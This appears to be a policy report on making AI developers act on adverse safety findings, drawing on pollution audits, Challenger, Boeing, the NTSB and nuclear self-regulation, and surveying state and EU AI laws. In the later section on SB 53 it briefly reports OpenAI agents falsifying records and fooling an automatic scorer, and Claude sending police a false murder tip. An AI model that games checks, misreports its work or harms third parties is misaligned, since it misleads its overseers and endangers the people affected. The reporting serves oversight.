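| Repeat measurement | Very little checking | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced | Officials checked the reports, but nobody remeasured on site |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Not among the reforms the board approved |

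The repeat measurements typically took place ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had colleges remeasure pollution at plants in the usual system, so they could compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit (within 25% of it), compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the standard. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

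Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the experiment can't fully explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings around their mean. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and its size depended partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reason to think those readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily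 before.

Honest audits hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits. The worst polluters cut back, but plants slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before, because the regulator was much less likely to punish them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest tests of AI models may likewise change little if nothing happens to a developer that fails them.

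### Why nobody knows which element worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Testing every combination of four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, too few per group for reliable results.

The elements also depend on one another. An auditor who earned a higher fee but faced no risk of a repeat measurement could keep the extra money. An auditor who faced repeat measurements but still relied on plants for work would have a reason to stay lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

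Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus may have had an effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors in the usual system also became more accurate after someone remeasured one of their plants, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence that checking alone improves accuracy.

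Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The pollution control board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurement in 2012, and the court gave permission in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said at the time that someone would double-check auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that nobody was repeating the measurements on site yet. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions it thought practical and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, held the board back.

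The statewide system left out the element that would have shown whether the others were working. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how honest audits were under that system, so the 80% fall in false reports is evidence only for the full package. Two other Indian states considered similar reforms but did not adopt them. National rules from August 2025 do provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

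gulzar05 (2015), a blogger on Indian public policy, objected that the experiment had an easy opponent. The old system was so bad that almost any independent audit would have beaten it. That is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere. Nobody has shown that AI testers invent results, and a tester such as METR would lose its reputation if it did. But the experiment also showed how a regulator could find out how accurate its testers are, which is to have someone else repeat a random sample of their tests.

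Random assignment would need some changes for AI. Few organisations can test a leading model, and learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial auditing. A developer could have the same tester for two or three years, provided the developer couldn't choose or dismiss it.

### Paperwork and missing standards

Inspectors can end up rewarding paperwork. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a discussion paper on 34 firms, lists new compulsory templates and checklists among the actions likely to earn a favourable verdict on remediation. Later inspection results can support a verdict but don't decide it, so a firm can pass even if inspectors find the same kind of fault again.

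This leniency makes sense because a firm can reduce a fault without eliminating it. Suppose a firm has cut the share of its audits with a certain fault from 10% to 5%. Inspectors who look at 60 audits will still have a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once, so a rule that failed the firm for any recurrence would usually punish a real improvement. The PCAOB does reject some remedies that exist only on paper. In the same analysis, unfavourable verdicts were associated with narrow or repetitive actions and with claims that lacked evidence.

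AI developers need this leniency less, because repeating a test on a model is often much cheaper than inspecting another audit. Checklists are a poor substitute for a retest where one is possible. For problems such as slow responses to staff warnings, inspectors may have to rely on documents, but they can also pick a few warnings at random and trace what happened to each.

A more serious objection is that AI safety lacks accounting's agreed standards, as Cotra's argument about unsettled methods implies. Even the auditors in Gujarat had numerical limits to compare their readings with. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose don't specify how safe a model has to be. Without a standard, a bonus for accuracy could also do harm. If a tester is paid for agreeing with a second tester about whether a model might undermine human control, the first has a reason to guess the usual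 opinion and leave out anything odd.

Standards won't solve everything, since accounting had many when Andersen passed its last review. Some of accounting's methods also need less agreement than others. Testers can already remeasure how often a particular jailbreak works or check whether a test environment has an internet connection. The 12-month rule mainly concerns how a firm runs itself, so an inspector could apply a version with a shorter deadline to a developer's monitoring or its handling of reports without first settling how dangerous the models are. The developer would have a fixed time to correct the weakness in private, and someone it had not appointed would decide whether it had succeeded.

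## What engineering and hazardous industries show

Engineers often find a danger in their employer's product before any auditor does. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

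This duty is hard to enforce. American states generally let engineers at manufacturing companies work without a licence, so there is usually no licence to revoke when an engineer keeps quiet. Engineers also risk their jobs if they go over a manager's head. Engineers at AI companies don't need a licence either.

Many engineers accept that the final decision belongs to managers. Roger Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger in January 1986. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he'd had his say, and that he would never take away managers' right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice.

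### The night before the Challenger launch

Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. Since 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the launch site would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past some of them, leaving black soot. Cold rubber is stiff, so it fills a gap more slowly. Boisjoly compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

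In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

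Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other executives decided to recommend the launch, though no engineer in the room had supported it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

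Lund testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Even on Challenger, five of the six joints of this type held, so it wasn't true that cold made them all fail.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The argument centred on two damaged flights, one cold and one at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter. The commission later looked at the undamaged flights too. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than 1 in 250. The engineers had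 blamed the cold before the accident, so the pattern wasn't just found by searching the data afterwards. But they had only a few hours to prepare, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he said he had no data to do it. Staff who raise a vague concern about an AI model may also need time and the full test records, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.

The officials who could have stopped the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy told the commission he had considered it a matter for his own level and that it had been settled there. The commission also found that he had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of O-ring damage, for six flights in a row, and that the officials above him did not know the restriction existed. His project did not class the damage as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted them. The launch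 director said he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known.

### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from the Challenger case. The shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to be damaged at all. When some were, engineers studied the damage, made a repair or adjustment, and concluded that there was enough margin to fly. The shuttle came back, so the next damaged O-ring looked like something the engineers already understood. After enough flights, they treated damage as normal and worried only if it was worse than before.

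A record of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A shuttle with a 5% chance of destruction on every flight would still have a 29% chance of completing 24 flights. None of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster had tested the O-rings near freezing, so they were even weaker evidence that launching in that cold was safe. The experiments on near misses suggest that individuals also treat survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

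Vaughan and the commission disagree about why managers approved the launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan at first also expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", but decided after reading the original documents that the commission had misunderstood NASA's technical language and that managers had consistently followed NASA's procedures. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls a calculation amoral when self-interest, economics or politics taints it and intentional wrongdoing or harm results. She considers the launch decision a mistake by people who believed the risk was acceptable.

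Good evidence supports her view. Losing a shuttle would harm NASA far more than a delay, so managers calculating NASA's interests would have favoured waiting. Hardy's refusal to override the contractor also counts against the idea that managers were reckless. The commission described much the same drift, writing that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk".

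But Vaughan's account explains the earlier flights better than the decision made the night before Challenger's launch. By then, Thiokol's engineers did not regard the O-ring damage as normal. Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failure could cost lives. He and Lund testified that having to prove the boosters unsafe was the reverse of the usual practice, so the managers were not simply following a routine. Normalisation probably explains why the managers thought the O-rings were good enough, and pressure from NASA, their customer, explains why they dropped their own engineers' advice so quickly.

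The two explanations call for different remedies. Penalties may deter managers who knowingly risk other people's lives, but they do little to deter those who think they are following the rules. Those managers need an outsider to compare current practice with the original limit. An AI developer has a similar problem if its staff stop investigating a monitor's alerts because earlier ones came to nothing.

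NASA repeated the mistake with the foam that often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. The foam had not caused a disaster before, but in 2003 a piece damaged Columbia's wing and another seven people died. Vaughan worked on that investigation, which reached similar conclusions.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

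The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, approve parts of the design on its behalf. The arrangement has a sensible purpose, since the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists and these employees knew the aircraft well. But Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

The Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee published its investigation in September 2020. According to AirInsight, the committee documented several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA important information. Business Jet Traveler reports that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

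Boeing also had an adverse finding from its own simulator in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee accepted that Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, but called its silence inexcusable. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. If the FAA had required simulator training for the new aircraft, Boeing could have lost up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, according to CBS News.

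In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% said they perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The survey gave Boeing evidence of the problem two years before the first crash, although it measured how people felt and doesn't show how many approvals were wrong. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible pressure on representatives, according to Claims Journal (2020).

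FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House committee quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). A regulator that delegates its checks to a company may come to depend on that company's judgement on other matters too.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually and made it illegal to interfere with their work. The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. Even so, in January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a MAX in flight, endangering 177 people. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* concludes that four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The FAA had certified that aircraft itself, which shows that an outside check doesn't help if the outsider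 can't see the fault.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. That month, the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates. By 2026, representatives had more legal protection than before the crashes, but they apparently still faced pressure.

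### Three designs

Hazardous industries have tried several ways to make companies respond to adverse findings without giving the examiner power to order changes. Three American examples differ in who sees the findings and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| | National Transportation Safety Board | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
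| Who does the examining | Government investigators, usually after an accident | Each chemical company examines itself | Staff of the institute and of other nuclear plants, at regular intervals |
| Who sees the result | The public | The trade association | The plant's owner and the industry's other chief executives |
| What a company risks by ignoring it | A public record of the refusal | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Embarrassment among its peers, higher insurance costs, and a visit from the regulator |

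### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. When it sends a recommendation to the US Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it adopts and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB records the outcome in a public database.

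Manufacturers and operators receive recommendations too. After a seaplane crash near Seattle killed ten people in 2022, investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail controls come apart. The NTSB made three recommendations to De Havilland Canada, which took over responsibility for the design. The company rewrote its maintenance manual, required mechanics to replace the lock ring every time they take the mechanism apart, and warned operators about unapproved seals. In April 2026 the NTSB closed all three recommendations as satisfied, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page.

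The NTSB closes about four in five of its safety recommendations as acceptable. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These vary so little that they are probably running totals rather than separate results for each year. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a rate of 90%, according to its annual report. Its website lists 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%, so the two counts must follow different rules.

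These rates make recipients look more responsive than they are, because they leave out recommendations that are still open. A recommendation that a recipient neither acts on nor refuses can stay out of the calculation for years. At the end of 2025, the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations to which the NTSB considered their response unacceptable. During that year, they satisfied only 36 recommendations and failed to satisfy 7.

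Journalists who counted differently found worse results. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations made to the FAA since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported that the rail regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations. Some of the others may still be under way, since the NTSB says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

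Another weakness of the NTSB's verdicts is that, under its *Status definitions*, it closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient's response indicates that the action is complete. That is suitable for a rewritten manual, which anyone can read, but it is weaker than a retest. A retest matters because a fix may not work. In 2025, a Philadelphia railway's old carriages kept catching fire, and two of the fires happened after its first attempts to reduce the risk.

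Publicity works best when the public is already paying attention. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report, with 50 recommendations, came a year after the crash. In July 2026, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy insisted that all 50 were necessary to prevent another such crash (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

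### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the chemical manufacturers' association started an environmental code, Responsible Care, and required every member to adopt it. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

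The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no targets for pollution. For example, a company had to work continually on reducing its waste, but it chose how much to reduce. Each year it assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

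King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the government's register of toxic emissions, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

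Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to belong to the Responsible Care programme. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. Toxic emissions fell by almost half across the industry during the period, and after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. Someone who saw only the members' falling emissions could easily have credited the programme with the decline.

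King and Lenox are cautious about the finding that members did worse. It disappeared when they compared each company only with its own earlier record, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured pollution and not accidents, where the programme might have done more good. The evidence does support the conclusion that membership brought no visible improvement in emissions.

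The likely reason is that every member enjoyed the better reputation, whether or not it had done the work. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones. A shared safety pledge by AI developers could have the same effect if nobody checks what each developer does.

The industry eventually accepted part of the criticism. In 2002 a representative responded to the research by noting that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

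### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that one more accident might shut down every reactor in the country, and within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO sends experienced people, many of them from other plants, to inspect and rate each plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives when they meet. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance at this meeting is compulsory. Michael Morris, who ran a large power company, said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant in Michigan but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units in Ohio. The ratings also affect what a plant pays the industry's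 own insurer, so a poor rating costs the plant money every year, even without an accident.

American reactors have become much more reliable since then. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became far rarer. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

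That is hard to prove, because every American nuclear operator joined INPO, leaving no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and closed some of their worst plants. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that output rose by about 10% when states opened their electricity markets to competition and larger companies bought reactors. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gave most of the credit to the power companies and also mentioned the insurer and other industry bodies.

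In *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney argues that money explains INPO's success. Under federal law, every reactor owner has to contribute if the cost of an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance, so owners have a direct interest in one another's safety. A plant that was not a member would also be nearly impossible to insure. The insurance argument is convincing, but the shared liability can't fully explain why the companies founded INPO. In 1979 each reactor's share was at most $5 million per accident, which was small compared with the cost of closing a plant. Congress didn't raise that limit to $63 million until 1988.

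The government regulator, the NRC, probably mattered more, because a chief executive who ignored a bad INPO rating risked NRC action as well as embarrassment. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, until the NRC shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant.

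INPO's secrecy makes it harder for the public to learn why its reviews miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO's visitors and the NRC's inspectors had missed the damage as it grew. The public can read the NRC's inspection reports to work out how the inspectors missed the damage, but it can't read INPO's.

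### Learning from mistakes before an accident

In December 1974, the pilots of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned other airlines.

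The FAA set up a confidential reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began handling the reports in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing the lessons.

A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. These limits answer the objection that immunity lets careless people off. The system has collected more than two million reports. They can reveal a danger that no single airline would recognise, but they can't show how common a mistake is, since nobody knows how many pilots don't report theirs.

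Someone still has to act on the warnings. After the 2025 midair collision near Washington, the NTSB found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. The FAA had access to the data all along. Controllers and pilots had got used to close passes there, much as NASA had got used to damaged O-rings.

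Companies also seem to learn more from faults they admit themselves. Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee used several decades of records to compare voluntary car recalls with those the US government had forced. In 2004 they reported that carmakers learned more from the voluntary ones, judging by their later recalls. They suggest that a company that resents an order tends to do only what it requires, while one that acts by choice is more likely to look for the cause.

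The comparison between voluntary and forced recalls is weakened by the fact that carmakers that recall cars voluntarily may already be better at finding their own faults. It also gives no reason to abolish forced recalls, since some "voluntary" recalls probably happen because carmakers know the government can order them. AI developers may similarly learn more from a finding if they can respond to it before anyone compels them to.

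### What the successes have in common

Nuclear operators and airlines both lose business when a competitor has a disaster, which gave them a reason to share warnings and put pressure on careless companies. Chemical companies had the same common interest after Bhopal, but their Responsible Care programme did not make its members improve faster. A common interest may be enough to start a programme, but members can still leave the hard work to others.

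INPO's inspectors knew enough to recognise poor work, and companies that ignored them faced consequences. Responsible Care had neither inspectors nor penalties. The NTSB has expert investigators but can press for its recommendations only through publicity, which may be why they often stay open for years. In aviation reporting, people who knew about a mistake could disclose it without risking their careers, but Boeing's representatives and Thiokol's engineers lacked that assurance.

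In each of the more successful cases, a public authority also had the power to impose penalties alongside the voluntary arrangement. The NRC could close a reactor, and the FAA could still punish pilots who did not report. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", partly because competition law limits how far companies may punish one another.

AI developers meet some of these conditions. There are only a few leading developers, just as there were only a few dozen nuclear operators. Anthropic also searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But nuclear operators mostly sold power in separate regions, so they could help one another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one might gain from a rival's accident, as long as the public blamed the rival and not AI in general.

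## Choosing rules that make developers respond

Six rules have helped make organisations in other fields respond to adverse findings. A board, regulator or legislator could adapt each one to AI developers, but each depended on a condition that is easy to leave out when copying the rule.

| Rule | Precedent | Condition it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses and pays the tester | Environmental audits in Gujarat | Engineering colleges remeasured a random sample of readings |
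| Someone other than the developer publishes the finding | The NTSB's accident reports | The NTSB can investigate without the company's consent |
| The developer gives a reasoned answer by a deadline | The US Secretary of Transportation's 90 days to answer the NTSB | The NTSB records each answer publicly and can judge it unacceptable |
| Someone repeats the test after the fix | The follow-up to *Gender Shades* | The auditors could get at the products themselves and kept to their own method |
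| Inaction has a consequence | Peer ratings of nuclear plants | A regulator stood behind the ratings and could close a plant |
| The person who reports a problem has protection | Pilots' confidential reports | NASA, which receives the reports, has no power over pilots' licences |

A developer's board can adopt most of these rules without waiting for a law. It could hire a tester whom managers can't fire, promise staff a reasoned answer within 30 days, and ask to see the result of every retest. But it can't credibly threaten its own company with a penalty, and a later board can drop the rules. A regulator can choose testers and publish findings only if the law gives it access to the models. Only a legislature can make participation compulsory, which would also stop developers from quietly dropping out.

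The rules work best together. If there is only a deadline, a developer may reply on time without addressing the finding, and a retest has little effect if the developer can keep a bad result private. Protecting staff leads them to report more warnings, but it doesn't require the developer to respond.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

Voluntary promises let companies try different methods and adjust them quickly, but the best-studied ones have an uneven record. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including red-teaming their models, protecting unreleased models from theft and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the companies kept these commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and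 looking for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights (the numerical values that make up a model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise quietly. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft, and some of the 16 mostly don't develop models. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since the companies might have done the same without them.

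The commitments themselves had a larger gap. Companies promised to test their models and report the results. Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators word for word from the commitments, and none measures whether a company fixed what its testers found, so a company could have scored 100% while dismissing every adverse finding.

### What the law required in December 2026

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Does it compel a response to a finding? |
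|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No, only disclosure, unless the developer's own framework promises a response |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in danger | The same as California |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; yearly audits start in 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in danger | The same, though developers must also publish the audit |
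| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; not yet operating | None | No, and they don't require developers to disclose anything |
| The EU's AI Act | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines from two days | Yes, if the Commission uses its powers |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold can miss a model that is just as capable but was trained with fewer operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year.

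The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The only other incident a developer has to report is a model deceiving it to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

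The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records. Lawyers could argue about whether fooling an automatic scorer counts as getting around OpenAI's monitoring, and whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't use such a request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

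SB 53 does not impose a general duty to fix the problems a finding reveals. But a large developer must follow its own safety framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, so breaking the promises in it would violate California law. The company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and to document why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail.

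However, OpenAI left itself a good deal of discretion. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold, and after an incident it "may" carry out a review to record the lessons. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The staff channel comes closest to a duty to respond. A large developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and must give them monthly updates on its investigation and actions. It must also share the reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring might have got more from this procedure than from their emails. But a monthly update that reads "still under review" would seem to satisfy the law.

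The protection against retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. The permitted recipients do not include outside testers, so these provisions would probably not protect a researcher for talking to METR, which Korbak says is why he lost his job at OpenAI.

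### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. That period can start as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules.

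The RAISE Act lost several of its stronger provisions before it was finalized. It originally required developers to have a third party review their safety plans and barred them from firing employees for flagging risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended Act has no section on whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

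Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law and its own safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

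The developer doesn't have to answer the recommendations. It could publish the same criticism every year and be penalized only if the criticism also showed a violation. One clause of the act appears to give even the attorney general only a redacted report, though another implies that the state may hold complete copies. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, which is better than letting it remove material without explanation.

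These state laws might also not last. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could replace all three laws with weaker or stronger national rules.

### Independent assessors in California

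On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may assess AI systems, citing concerns raised by recent incidents, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits that assess compliance with state law.

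The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law doesn't require any developer to hire an assessor or undergo an audit. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading about SB 813. A developer that hires an assessor may pay market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result.

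An early draft of the law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Legislators removed this presumption, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

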